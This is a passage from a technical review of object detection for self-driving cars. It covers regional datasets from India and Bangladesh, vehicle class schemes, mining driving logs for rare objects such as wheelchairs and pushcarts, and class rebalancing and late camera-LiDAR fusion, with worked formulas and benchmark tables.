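| TourCar | 76.9 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Pedestrian | 28.6 | 22.5 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Motorcycle, no rider | 23.7 | 25.3 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
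| Scooter, no rider | 42.4 | 38.1 | 27.0 | 23.7 |
| Motorcycle with rider | 59.3 | 61.5 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| Scooter with rider | 66.3 | 64.7 | 52.3 | 50.6 |
| All ten (mAP) | 50.0 | 52.0 | 44.3 | 44.9 |

Pretraining CenterPoint on nuScenes raised its mAP by two points, almost entirely because of buses. The other nine classes rose by an average of 0.04 points, with gains on trucks and vans offset by losses on pedestrians and scooters. With the ten classes merged into vehicles, riders and pedestrians, the pretrained model scored 55.8, slightly below the 56.4 of the model trained from scratch.

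Pre-training on KITTI raised SECOND's overall score by about half a point. The score for vans rose a great deal from almost nothing, while the score for buses fell. nuScenes has thousands of labelled buses and KITTI has no bus class, which may explain why the bus score rose with nuScenes pre-training and fell with KITTI. But this reasoning doesn't explain why the pedestrian score fell by six points with nuScenes, which has more than 200,000 pedestrian boxes. Each version has only one published result, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. Dokania and colleagues conclude that this kind of pre-training usually helps, but their results support that only weakly.

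IDD-3D has more boxes for pedestrians than for any other class, yet detectors scored far lower on pedestrians than on cars, trucks and buses, even with a looser matching rule. Dokania and colleagues attribute this to size, because larger objects return more laser points. Collecting more local recordings would not increase the number of points each pedestrian returns.

When trained from scratch, both detectors scored highest on "TourCar", a class that the paper never defines. It most likely means auto-rickshaws, because Dokania and colleagues say their labels include auto-rickshaws and none of the other nine scored classes fits them. The paper also lists TourCar among the common classes, which would be surprising for tourist vehicles but not for auto-rickshaws in Hyderabad. If TourCar does mean auto-rickshaws, the result agrees with DriveIndia's. This is an inference from the class list, so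 it is worth checking some of the labelled boxes before using the data.

Annotators labelled seven more classes in IDD-3D that the team did not use for training or scoring. The dataset covers hand carts and animals, according to the paper, but neither is among the ten scored classes, so both must be among these seven. Although IDD-3D was built to include such objects, its results leave them out, as those of nuScenes did.

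### What to call the vehicles

Saha and colleagues labelled the vehicles in BNVD with the names people use in Bangladesh. The dataset has separate classes for the "CNG" (an auto-rickshaw that runs on compressed natural gas), the easybike, the pedal rickshaw and the bhotbhoti (a three-wheeler with a single-cylinder diesel engine). Local annotators know these names, and each usually refers to a recognisable shape.

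The detectors recognised most of these vehicles well. YOLOv8 scored an AP of 96.4 on bhotbhotis and 92.1 on CNGs, compared with 88.1 on cars. Part of this lead comes from framing, because bhotbhotis were often photographed close up and cars from a distance. About 45% of bhotbhotis in BNVD are more than 300 pixels tall, but only 4% of cars are. Wheelbarrows scored 91.0, far above the pushcarts in DriveIndia, and close-ups may have helped there too.

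Local names mean little to researchers elsewhere, and a workshop can build a new kind of vehicle that fits no existing class. Some local names also separate vehicles by their use. Saha and colleagues distinguish a "shopping van", used to sell goods, from a "van", used to carry passengers or goods, though the two look much alike. Both classes had a lower AP than the bhotbhoti class.

The classes in *BadODD*, based on wheels, power and size, avoid these problems:

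| Class | Wheels | Power | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-rickshaw | three | gas or electric | medium |
| Three-wheeler | three | pedals | small |
| Cart | two or three | pushed or pulled by a person or animal | small |
| Wheelchair | two | human | small |
| Priority vehicle | any | any, with a siren on top | any |

Knowing these characteristics could also help the car, since a vehicle with pedals will be slower than one with an engine. Cameras don't always capture them, however. If an owner fits a battery and motor to a pedal rickshaw, its class changes but its appearance may hardly change. Annotators then have to guess the class, and the detector has to learn a distinction that may not be visible in the images.

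Varma and colleagues could not define IDD labels such as "caravan", "trailer" and "parking" precisely enough to prevent confusion, so they arranged the labels in four levels with 7, 16, 26 and 30 classes. Each broader class combines the finer ones that people were most likely to mix up. A model that confuses two similar labels loses points at a fine level but not at a level where they are merged. Their segmentation model had an mIoU of 66.6 with 26 classes, 72.6 with 16 and 85.9 with 7.

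IDD also has fallback labels, including one for vehicles that fit no other class, like "other-vehicle" in SemanticKITTI. The team later moved trailers into that class because they covered few pixels and appeared in only a few drives. Fallback classes are hard to learn because they have no typical appearance, and the model's IoU for "vehicle fallback" was below 25.

For a car, a combination of these methods seems best. Annotators could record the local name, and software could convert it to broader classes or to characteristics such as the number of wheels. If annotators recorded only "vehicle", software could not recover "bhotbhoti" from the label.

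### Combining datasets with different classes

A team with a few thousand local images will often want to add a large foreign dataset, but matching the labels by name can cause errors. A "van" in BNVD is a three-wheeler, while a van in KITTI has four wheels. Datasets may also use different names for the same object. An auto-rickshaw is a "CNG" in BNVD, an "auto-rickshaw" in DriveIndia and a "motorcycle" in nuScenes.

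A class can also be broader in one dataset than in another. Waymo's "vehicle" class includes trucks and buses, which nuScenes' "car" class excludes. In tests of *Bi3D* (2023), a method for adapting LiDAR detectors to new places, a detector trained on Waymo lost accuracy on nuScenes because it also drew boxes around trucks and buses.

Leaving a type of vehicle unlabelled does more damage than putting it in a broad class. Suppose 10,000 images with boxes around auto-rickshaws are combined with 10,000 from a similar city without those boxes, and each image shows two auto-rickshaws. The detector then trains on 20,000 auto-rickshaws as objects and another 20,000 as background. Adding images from Karlsruhe would be safer, because they contain almost no auto-rickshaws to mislabel. A collection with boxes for only one type of vehicle, such as auto-rickshaws, causes the reverse problem, because every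 car in it counts as background.

The training program can reduce the harm from missing labels by not penalizing the detector for predicting an auto-rickshaw in images whose annotators were not looking for them. The detector then learns nothing about auto-rickshaws from those images, but it can still learn about cars. Annotators also have to draw boxes the same way across datasets, which is a particular problem for riders on two-wheelers.

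To compare two driving datasets, many researchers reduce both to the classes they share. *DrivIng* (2026), a multi-sensor dataset, labels 12 categories. To use the nuScenes software and scoring, it merges them into nine, then drops animals because there are too few, leaving eight. *Train Till You Drop* (2024) compares nuScenes with PandaSet by putting PandaSet's pedicabs into a "2-wheeled" class with bicycles, motorcycles and personal mobility devices. Merging makes the comparison possible but removes the classes that a regional dataset adds. A better plan is to use the merged classes for comparison and train the detector that will go into the car on the full list.

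### What local recording still misses

Local data help most with vehicles that are common locally. BadODD has 17,741 boxes around auto-rickshaws and 6,323 around cars, so almost any recording of traffic there would include many auto-rickshaws. Only three of its 78,943 objects are wheelchairs, with two in the training set, none in the validation set and one in the test set. DriveIndia has no wheelchair class at all. Wheelchair users are rare in traffic recordings almost everywhere, so recording in a different country does not solve the shortage.

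Data collected in one part of a region may not represent the rest. IDD comes from two cities and their outskirts, and IDD-3D from one. Kumar and colleagues note that DriveIndia does not represent hilly areas or the cities of northern and north-eastern India. DriveIndia also has no class for e-rickshaws or cycle-rickshaws. An earlier study that tested a detector around Delhi had listed both among the vehicles missing from foreign data. Saha and colleagues consider Indian and Pakistani roads similar to those in Bangladesh but note that the local vehicles differ.

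Most of these recordings were made in daylight. Dokania and colleagues drove only by day, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that night scenes are underrepresented. BadODD includes night images in all its splits, and about 8% of the labelled vehicles in BNVD are in night scenes. Saha and colleagues report a mAP of 86.7 at night and 93.1 by day. However, their night, day and dim-light tests together cover nearly every box in the dataset, so they must include images the detector was trained on, and the scores don't measure how well it would work on a new night drive.

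Scores on the same dataset can also differ between papers. The BadODD team reports a mAP of 70 for YOLOv8. *Automatic Vehicle Detection Using DETR* (Fahad, Arean and colleagues, 2025) reports 29.5 for a medium-sized YOLOv8 and 43.8 for Co-DETR, a slower and more accurate detector. The two papers used different training settings and perhaps calculated mAP differently, so comparing 43.8 with 70 would wrongly suggest that Co-DETR is worse than YOLOv8.

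Labelling takes a lot of work even with help from a detector. For their 2025 dataset, Sharma and colleagues recruited about 565 students, and an average of five checked each image. The students submitted 1.8 million boxes, which the team combined into about 316,000 by majority vote. A detector had already drawn most of these boxes, and the students left about 83% unchanged. They changed the class of 7.3%, deleted 6.7%, moved 1.6% and added 1.3%.

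Correcting a detector's boxes saves time, but it may work poorly for rare objects. The students deleted five times as many boxes as they added. The detector may have drawn too many boxes, or people may notice wrong boxes more easily than missing ones. If missing boxes are harder to notice, a vehicle that the detector did not recognise would often stay unlabelled, and the next detector would learn to treat it as background.

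Local datasets can be reused for new purposes. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), which tests whether AI models detect road hazards, reuses images from RSUD20K and from TFP-BD, a set of 23,678 images from traffic videos in Dhaka. It adds labels for the type of hazard, its severity and what a driver should do, without new recordings of the streets.

Fine-tuning can also make a detector worse where it used to work, which engineers call forgetting. Training changes the weights to suit the local images, and if the old images are left out, nothing penalises new mistakes on them. Dokania and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both measured their fine-tuned detectors on Indian traffic, so their results don't show how much accuracy the detectors lost elsewhere. IDD's cross-dataset test suggests how large the loss could be in a bad case: a model trained only on Indian images scored 27 points below the local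 one in Germany. A company that drives in both Phoenix and Bengaluru would have to keep some Phoenix images in the training mix and test in both cities after every update, or maintain two detectors.

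## Finding rare objects in recorded driving

Self-driving fleets record far more than anyone can label, so a team that needs more examples of pushcarts or wheelchair users may already have some on disk. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a dataset of unusual traffic situations from its own logs. In one case study, the researchers searched 6,391,012 miles of driving. Watching all of it would take about 256,000 hours if the cars averaged 25 miles per hour. Automatic rules narrowed it to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the original distance.

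### The mining loop

Engineers call this kind of search data mining, and they usually run it as a loop:

1. They train a detector on the recordings that already have labels.
2. They run it on unlabelled recordings and score each object or image by how useful a label would be.
3. They send the highest-scoring ones to annotators until the budget runs out.
4. They add the new labels to the training data, retrain the detector and start again.

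Suppose the labeling budget covers 1,000 images and one image in 2,000 shows a pushcart. A random selection would contain 0.5 pushcart images on average. If scoring raises the share to one in 20, the selection would contain 50. The number of pushcart images therefore depends on the score, for which engineers use four main signals.

The simplest is **low confidence**. A box with a score of 0.95 probably shows an object the detector already recognises, while an auto-rickshaw that gets 0.45 for "car" may be worth labelling. But a car 80 metres away, or one mostly hidden behind a bus, may also get 0.45. Such cars are hard to detect but not rare, so labelling more of them would help little. Selecting by low confidence also misses confident mistakes, such as an auto-rickshaw that scores 0.9 as a car.

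A second signal is **disagreement between models**, which Sharma and colleagues used to choose images in Bengaluru. The engineers train several detectors that differ only in their random starting weights and compare their scores for the same object:

variance = (1/N) × Σ (sⱼ − s̄)²

Here N is the number of detectors, sⱼ is the score from detector j, and s̄ is the average score. If five detectors give an object 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, where 0 means the detector missed it, the variance is 0.14. For a car with scores between 0.85 and 0.95, the variance is about 0.001. Distant and hidden objects also cause disagreement, so variance has the same main weakness as low confidence.

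**Low density** means that few other objects have similar features. An oddly shaped truck, for example, has far fewer close matches than an ordinary car. An auto-rickshaw can stand out in this way even if the detector labels it a car with high confidence.

The last signal is **similarity to a query**, which may be a phrase such as "a person in a wheelchair" or an example picture. It is the only one of the four that lets engineers search for a particular object.

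### Waymo's rare example mining

Jiang and colleagues at Waymo tested the middle two signals in their 2022 study, which also compared human with automatic labels. They kept the labels for a random 10% of the Waymo training data and treated the other 90% as unlabelled. Their labelling budget was 1,268 tracks, each following one object through a recording, or about 3% of the unlabelled tracks. They selected whole tracks because labelling tools make that cheaper than labelling frame by frame.

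They first trained a LiDAR detector on the labelled 10% and ran it on all the recordings. For each predicted box, they cut out the matching part of the detector's feature grid and compressed it into a short list of numbers. They then trained a flow model, a neural network that estimates how common a given set of features is. It maps the features x to a point z on a standard bell curve, where the probability is easy to calculate:

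log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, with a single feature and the mapping z = (x − 5) ÷ 2, the correction is log ½, or −0.69. An object with x = 5 lies at the centre of the curve and has a log-probability of −0.92 − 0.69 = −1.61. An object with x = 11 lies three standard deviations from the centre and has a log-probability of −5.42 − 0.69 = −6.11, which makes its features about 90 times less likely. The rareness score is the log-probability with its sign reversed, so the second object ranks as rarer.

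Annotators would then take the highest-ranked box, check that it contained a real object and label the whole track. The program deleted all other predictions that overlapped that track and moved on to the next box. When the budget ran out, a program labelled everything else, and the team retrained the detector on the combined labels. The team didn't need new annotations for the experiment because it could reveal the labels it had withheld.

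To separate rare objects from hard ones, the team also tried a filter that kept only objects that had more than 200 laser points and were less than 50 metres from the sensor. The table compares four ways of choosing the 1,268 tracks. "Large" means longer than 7 metres and is used as a stand-in for "rare".

| Tracks chosen by | Share of large vehicles | AP, all vehicles | AP, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
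| Random selection | 2.6% | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| Disagreement between five detectors | 13.7% | 86.9 | 35.3 |
| Disagreement, after filtering | 24.6% | 88.6 | 47.8 |
| Low density | 30.6% | 88.2 | 48.3 |

Selecting objects by disagreement without filtering found five times as many large vehicles as random selection, but the retrained detector was no better at detecting them. Most were probably too distant or too well hidden to be of much use for training. Filtering out such objects raised the AP by 12.5 points for the same number of labels. The team also used the withheld labels to pick the objects that the detector had boxed worst or least confidently. Training on those gave an AP of only 34.1 on large vehicles, which is good evidence against simply labelling the objects that a detector handles worst.

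In these four tests, the detector labelled the remaining tracks. The best version combined low density with the filter and used a stronger labelling program. With the same share of human labels, it raised the AP on large vehicles from the 43.6 given earlier to 57.1, close to the 60.2 of the detector trained entirely on human labels. With twice the mining budget, when people had labelled about 15% of the tracks, the AP reached 61.2.

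These gains may not carry over to auto-rickshaws. The team counted vehicles of 3 to 7 metres as regular, so an auto-rickshaw 2.6 metres long would be in neither the regular nor the large group. Large vehicles are also easy to find without a flow model. Choosing the largest predicted boxes gave an AP of 49.8 on large vehicles, slightly higher than choosing objects with low density, but a lower AP on vehicles overall (86.5 against 88.2). Choosing by low density is more useful when nobody knows in advance what kind of rare object to look for.

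The method also needs a predicted box, so if the detector outputs nothing for a pushcart, the flow model has no features to score. Some of what the method ranks as rare is of little use. The rarest objects in the Waymo data included flatbed trailers and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also boxes around loading ramps and a few labelling errors. Finding those errors is useful, but it uses up part of the budget.

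### Naming the target

A test on nuScenes suggests that naming the target objects helps to find them. Tsujimoto (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, cut objects out of more than 40,000 images and used two statistical methods to pick about 10,000 unusual objects. A vision-language model then captioned each one. About 1,000 captions matched the target classes, mainly bicycles and motorcycles, and about 6,000 described other uncommon objects.

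Tsujimoto then trained the LiDAR detector CenterPoint on a random 10% of the training data plus another 10% chosen in different ways.

| Training data | Motorcycle AP | Bicycle AP | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 24.8 | 4.3 | 39.6 |
| Random 20% | 31.1 | 7.5 | 43.3 |
| Random 10% + 10% with any uncommon object | 31.2 | 7.8 | 44.0 |
| Random 10% + 10% with bicycles or motorcycles | 34.6 | 11.2 | 44.7 |
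| All the data | 55.3 | 37.4 | 56.3 |

Searching for uncommon objects in general hardly helped with motorcycles and bicycles, while searching for those two classes specifically added more than three points to each. Tsujimoto stresses that this last selection reaches 80% of the full-data mAP with a fifth of the data, but a random fifth reaches 77%. Training on all the data more than triples the AP for bicycles, so better selection did not make up for having fewer examples.

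### Searching with words and pictures

Companies have searched their driving logs by query for years. According to 9to5Google (2020), Waymo's engineers used to look for people on scooters by searching for objects of a certain height moving at up to 20 miles per hour, which also returned too many other objects. They replaced such rules with a tool built on the image recognition behind Google Photos, and indexed 20 million miles of driving. In an example from Waymo (2020), an engineer could submit any photo of a cactus, including one from outside the company's logs, and get back recordings of similar objects.

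Such tools rely on a network that turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places images with similar content close together. Many newer networks do the same for text, so that the phrase "a farm tractor" lands near pictures of tractors. The program then ranks images by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the program can store the image vectors in advance, a new query takes seconds.

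### SearchAD and what its annotators found

Measuring how well such a search works requires knowing every image that contains the object. Researchers at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences built *SearchAD* for this purpose. They combined 423,798 images from 11 public datasets and had annotators search all of them for 90 rare categories. The work took eight months and at least 7,000 hours, an average of more than a minute per image. Annotators reviewed each image at least twice, and the researchers checked a 10% sample of every batch, requiring 98% accuracy. Datasets such as CODA and OpenAD also contain rare objects, but their makers selected the images beforehand, which makes the objects too easy to find.

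The table shows how many of the 90 categories appear in each source. The category and box counts cover only the training and validation images, because the test labels are secret.

| Source | Images | Rare categories found | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 2,239 | 18 | 2,098 |
| WildDash2 | 5,068 | 80 | 5,032 |
| ACDC | 8,012 | 60 | 7,471 |
| IDD | 10,003 | 52 | 12,192 |
| KITTI | 14,999 | 47 | 9,840 |
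| Cityscapes | 24,998 | 75 | 31,037 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 25,000 | 86 | 35,093 |
| EuroCity Persons | 47,335 | 76 | 33,081 |
| nuScenes (front and rear cameras) | 80,314 | 56 | 166,152 |
| BDD100K | 100,000 | 80 | 83,102 |
| Mapillary Sign | 105,830 | 90 | 128,167 |

KITTI's class list has only eight entries, but its images contain at least 47 of these categories, so many objects missing from its labels were already in the recordings. Variety seems to matter more than the number of images. WildDash2 has 80 categories in 5,068 images, while nuScenes has 56 categories in 16 times as many images. nuScenes has the most boxes, partly because the same objects appear in many consecutive frames. Some categories on the list, such as traffic cones and rubbish bins, are not very rare, but the 30 rarest each appear in fewer than 250 of 344,966 images.

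### How to score a search

A search returns a ranked list of images, so its scores differ somewhat from a detector's. Suppose three of ten images show a wheelchair, and the search ranks those three first, fourth and eighth.

R-precision is the fraction of the top R results that are relevant, where R is the total number of relevant images, here three. One of the top three results shows a wheelchair, so R-precision is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%.

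Average precision takes the precision at the position of each relevant image and averages the results. At position one it is 1 out of 1, at position four 2 out of 4, and at position eight 3 out of 8:

AP = (1 + 0.5 + 0.375) ÷ 3 = 0.625, or 62.5%

Mean average precision again averages over all categories, but unlike a detector's mAP, it does not depend on where the object is in the image.

### How well the search works

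*SearchAD* tested eight models zero-shot, meaning without training them on the new labels. The best text search, by NARADIO, had a mean average precision of 14.27%, and the next best had 9.59%. Most of the other models reduce an image to one or a few vectors, which can easily lose a small object. NARADIO takes larger images and compares the query with 4,096 separate patches. Searching with five example pictures instead of text reached 8.31% at best.

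These scores are low but far better than chance. NARADIO's mean R-precision was 17.9%, which for a category with 100 relevant images would mean about 18 of them in the first 100 results. By comparison, if a category appears in 250 of 344,966 images, 100 random images would contain 0.07 relevant images on average. The search can therefore save annotators a lot of work, although most of the relevant images remain further down the list.

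Training on the labelled images raised the text score of one model, BLIP2, from 9.14% to 12.06%, and its picture score from 7.95% to 11.13%. The training and test images share the same 90 categories, so these gains do not show how much the search would improve for types of object that nobody had labelled.

Small objects remain the main difficulty. In text searches, BLIP2 scored 13.51% on the largest third of the objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. In picture searches, its score rose from 7.95% to 12.46% when it compared the query pictures with separate regions of each image instead of only the whole image.

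The paper's supplement gives average precision by category. The table lists the best score of any zero-shot model for several of the road users discussed here.

| Category | Best text search | Best picture search |
|---|---|---|
| Carriage | 46.4% | 42.0% |
| Three-wheeler | 36.6% | 21.3% |
| Pushchair | 30.6% | 12.1% |
| Person with sticks or crutches | 16.6% | 1.0% |
| Wheeled walking frame | 10.9% | 1.2% |
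| Wheelchair | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| Bicycle trailer | 4.2% | 3.0% |

Three-wheelers are among the easier categories to find, and many of them are probably auto-rickshaws, since IDD is one of the sources. However, the results depend heavily on the model, with MetaCLIP2 scoring 36.6%, NARADIO 27.0% and OpenCLIP 10.0%. Frequent categories also tend to score higher, because even a poor ranking puts some relevant images near the top.

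Wheelchairs are much harder to find, and all eight models scored below 6% with text prompts. Wheelchairs are small in most images and resemble pushchairs, walking frames and shopping trolleys. Example pictures worked better than text for wheelchairs, though not for most categories, so it makes sense to try both.

The wording of a query can also determine the result. For the query "Rollator", a name for a wheeled walking frame, the detector Grounding DINO gave the car in front a higher score than the walking frame. The query "A person walking with their rollator" worked better. In a search for cows, the top five results of every model included at least one traffic sign with a cow on it.

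### Letting a multimodal model choose the clips

A large multimodal model can judge a whole traffic situation instead of matching single objects. Xu and colleagues used Google's Gemini this way to search Waymo's logs for certain unusual objects, alongside rules for roadworks, sudden lane changes and other events. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model as its main filter. The dataset comes from Motional, the company behind nuScenes, and is meant for training and testing how cars decide what to do.

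They cut logs that engineers had already narrowed down into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro received one front-camera image per second of each clip, with instructions to describe the scene, summarise what the car did, list anything unusual and say whether it had affected the car. It then gave the clip a score from 1 to 10:

- **1–2:** routine driving
- **3–4:** something unusual is visible, but the car did not need to react
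- **5–6:** the car had to adjust, for example by slowing down or yielding
- **7–8:** the car had to manage a higher risk, for example by braking hard
- **9–10:** an extremely rare and dangerous situation

Clips with a score of 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds, and 81.3% of them scored 5 or 6.

These scores count an unusual object only if it changed what the car did. That rule suits a dataset about decisions, since a wheelchair user waiting on the pavement may not require the car to make one, but it is much less suitable for selecting a detector's training data. If a car passes 100 pushcarts and slows down for ten, the rule would discard the other 90. Many of those may be close and clearly visible, which would make them the kind of rare but easy examples that helped most in Waymo's experiments.

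A more serious problem is that the car's reaction depends on what it detected. If it failed to detect a pushcart and drove past without slowing down, the rule lowers the clip's score, even though such clips are the most useful for training its detector. Experts checked only the clips that scored 5 or more, so the 81.72% measures the selection's precision but not its recall, and doesn't account for clips lost this way.

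*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a selection rule based only on how rare the objects are. Each object or other element e in an image gets a rarity value:

r(e) = log [(N + α) ÷ (nₑ + α)]

Here N is the number of images, nₑ is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With 200,000 images and α = 1, an element found in 20 images has a rarity of 9.2, and one found in 180,000 has a rarity of 0.1. The program adds up the rarity values for each image and corrects for the number of objects, so that a street full of ordinary cars does not outrank an otherwise empty street with a wheelchair user. This rule would keep the 90 pushcarts if the image descriptions mention them.

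For training a detector, it would be better to score how unusual an object is separately from whether the car reacted. Engineers could then keep the clear views of rare objects and prioritize clips in which the car should have reacted but did not.

### What a search cannot find

A text or picture query finds an object only if somebody thinks to search for it. An engineer in California may search for wheelchairs and horses but not for a bhotbhoti. Searches based on low density or detector disagreement don't require naming the object, but they work only if at least one detector has drawn a box around it. Running several kinds of search reduces these gaps, and in *SearchAD* each of the eight text models was the best at finding at least one category.

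An unsuccessful search is also weak evidence that an object is absent. Average precision for wheelchairs is below 6%, so the first few pages of results may contain none even if the recordings contain dozens. A team that wants to know how often wheelchair users appear in its logs would still have to check a random sample by hand.

A search can only find objects that the cars recorded. Huang and colleagues drew all their clips from US cities, so their filter will find few auto-rickshaws, if any, however good it is. A company that plans to drive in Bengaluru has to record there first, and can then search those recordings for the pushcarts and wheelchair users that a random sample would mostly miss.

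## Training on few real examples or on generated ones

A search of recorded driving may find a few dozen pushcarts or e-scooter riders, but a detector trained on them in the usual way may still miss most others. Engineers can give these examples more weight in training, use what a model has learned from other data, or generate artificial examples.

### Why common classes dominate training

Training reduces the loss, a single number that adds up the detector's errors, and most of the loss comes from common classes. If every labelled box in nuScenes contributed equally to the loss, cars would account for 42% of the total and strollers for 0.09%. Reducing the loss on cars by 1% would then lower the total more than four times as much as eliminating every error on strollers.

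One response is resampling, which shows the detector images with rare classes more often. A common rule for the share of draws that go to class c is

p(c) = n(c)^q ÷ Σ n(j)^q

Here n(c) is the number of images with class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The engineer chooses q between 1, which keeps the original proportions, and 0, which gives every class the same share and is known as class-balanced resampling. With 10,000 images of cars and 100 of strollers, the share of draws that go to strollers is:

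- q = 1: 100 ÷ 10,100 = 1%
- q = ½: 10 ÷ (100 + 10) = 9%
- q = 0: 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

At q = 0, each stroller image appears about 50 times in 10,100 draws, so the detector may memorise those 100 strollers instead of learning what strollers have in common. Driving images are also hard to balance because those with strollers usually contain cars, so repeating them repeats the cars as well.

Focal loss leaves the images alone and reduces the weight of examples that the detector already gets right:

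FL = −α × (1 − p)^γ × ln p

Here p is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct answer, γ controls how quickly easy examples lose weight, and α is an optional weight for a class. With γ = 0 and α = 1, this is the ordinary loss. The table uses γ = 2 and α = 1 and shows 1,000 cars with p = 0.95 and one stroller with p = 0.2.

| | Ordinary loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cars together | 51.3 | 0.13 |
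| One stroller | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Stroller's share of the total | 3% | 89% |

"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" (2017) introduced focal loss, mainly to keep thousands of easy background boxes from outweighing the few that contain an object during training. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly, whether or not they are rare, so a car almost hidden behind a bus can count as much as a rarely seen stroller.

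Neither method adds new examples. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO-3D*, point out that rebalancing also often lowers accuracy on common classes. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, report that CBGS, a method that repeats LiDAR scans with rare objects and pastes in extra copies of those objects, works well for classes such as bicycles but does little for strollers and debris. In their tests, the standard form of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint, trained with focal loss, had an AP of 0.1 on both strollers and children.

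### A benchmark for rare classes

The official nuScenes score drops or merges most rare classes, so it cannot show whether a method helps them. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2023) introduced a benchmark that scores 18 nuScenes classes separately, in three groups:

- **Common (more than 50,000 boxes):** car, adult, truck, barrier, traffic cone
- **Medium (5,000 to 50,000):** trailer, bus, construction vehicle, motorcycle, bicycle, construction worker, pushable or pullable object
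- **Rarest (fewer than 5,000):** child, police officer, stroller, personal mobility, emergency vehicle, debris

The list includes e-scooters under "personal mobility" but still has no class for wheelchairs or animals. Pushcarts share a class with luggage and rubbish bins, and any auto-rickshaws are still grouped with motorcycles.

In early results, a detector could score well on common classes and still do poorly on rare ones. CMT, a 2023 detector that combines cameras and LiDAR, had a mAP of 79.9 on the common classes and 4.8 on the rarest, even after training on all 18 classes.

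Scores for the rarest classes are also uncertain, because if the dataset's personal mobility boxes were spread evenly over its scenes, the validation set would have only about 70 of them.

### Partial credit for calling a child an adult

The benchmark has a second metric that penalizes mistaking a child for an adult less than a false alarm on an empty road, because the car can still brake for the child. The metric uses the nuScenes class hierarchy, in which "child", "adult" and "stroller" belong to "pedestrian", and "pedestrian" belongs to "object".

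Suppose a detector outputs 20 boxes labelled "child" in a scene with 10 children. Five of the boxes are on children, ten on adults, two on traffic cones and three on nothing.

- **Strict scoring** counts 15 false positives, so precision is 5 ÷ 20 = 25%.
- **Scoring within the broader class** ignores the ten boxes on adults, so precision is 5 ÷ 10 = 50%.
- **Scoring within all objects** also ignores the two on traffic cones, so precision is 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5%.

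Recall for children is 50% in every case. A detector that labels every child as an adult would therefore still score zero on children. Its score for adults would improve, because the boxes around children no longer count as false positives.

Ma and colleagues combined the LiDAR detector CenterPoint with a camera detector. The system's AP on strollers rose from 37.7 to 51.5 when they ignored confusion within the broader class, and to 52.4 when they ignored confusion with any class, so most of its class errors on strollers were between related classes.

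### Late fusion step by step

CenterPoint removed duplicate boxes by comparing boxes from similar classes with each other, so it could delete a "child" box if an "adult" box in the same place had higher confidence. Before adding a camera, the team limited the comparison to boxes of the same class and gave all classes one shared, larger output network. These changes raised mAP over the 18 classes from 31.2 to 39.2.

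They also trained the detector to give each object its broader labels, such as "pedestrian" and "object" for a child. This encourages the detector to learn features from the many examples of adults that also help it detect the few children. The change added 1.2 points.

Late fusion, which combines the finished outputs of two separately trained detectors, brought a larger gain:

1. CenterPoint finds objects in the LiDAR scan and puts a 3D box around each. It locates objects well, but a stroller returns so few laser points that even people struggle to recognise one.
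2. DINO, a 2D camera detector, finds and classifies objects in the images, which show details such as a police uniform.
3. A program projects each 3D box onto the image and matches it to a camera box if their IoU is high enough.
4. The program discards camera boxes without a match and multiplies the scores of unmatched LiDAR boxes by 0.4.
5. If two matched boxes have different classes, the program keeps the position and size from the LiDAR and takes the class and score from the camera.
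6. If the classes agree, the program combines the scores.

For the last step, the program first rescales each detector's scores to make them comparable, since LiDAR detectors are often underconfident. It then uses

p(c | camera, LiDAR) ∝ p(c | camera) × p(c | LiDAR) ÷ p(c)

where p(c) is the prior, or how likely the class is before looking at either sensor. The formula assumes that, for a given class, the two scores are independent.

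As an example, take a camera score of 0.6 for "stroller", a LiDAR score of 0.3 and a prior of 0.1:

- Stroller: 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 1.8
- Not a stroller: 0.4 × 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.31
- Combined probability: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 0.31) = 0.85

The LiDAR score supports the camera score because it is three times the prior, even though it looks low. With a prior of 0.5, the same two scores would combine to only 0.39.

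A 2D camera detector helps with rare classes because 2D boxes are cheaper to draw than 3D ones, so more training data is available. DINO, for example, was trained on COCO and then on nuImages. Matching boxes in the image also avoids estimating distance from a picture. In one comparison, fusion with DINO scored 5.9 on the rarest classes when boxes were matched in 3D and 16.7 when they were matched in the image.

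The next table shows the effect of adding each part in turn.

| Added to the detector | mAP, all 18 classes | mAP, six rarest |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint with shared output network | 39.2 | 3.5 |
| Broader labels | 40.4 | 4.3 |
| DINO, matched in the image | 47.9 | 14.4 |
| nuImages as extra training data for DINO | 49.8 | 18.6 |
| Rescaled scores | 50.5 | 18.7 |
| Combined scores | 51.4 | 20.0 |

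The best earlier result on the six rarest classes was 12.8, from BEVFusion, which trains one network on data from both sensors. Most of the improvement came from adding DINO and giving it more images. The team tuned the rescaling and the priors on validation data, and the benchmark also uses validation scenes. If the scenes were the same, the last 1.4 points of improvement may be slightly overstated.

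The gains differed widely between classes. Late fusion reached an AP of 58.1 on pushable and pullable objects, compared with 34.1 for CMT, and 19.3 on personal mobility, compared with 4.1. It reached only 8.8 on children, possibly because a small child nearby can look like a tall adult farther away.

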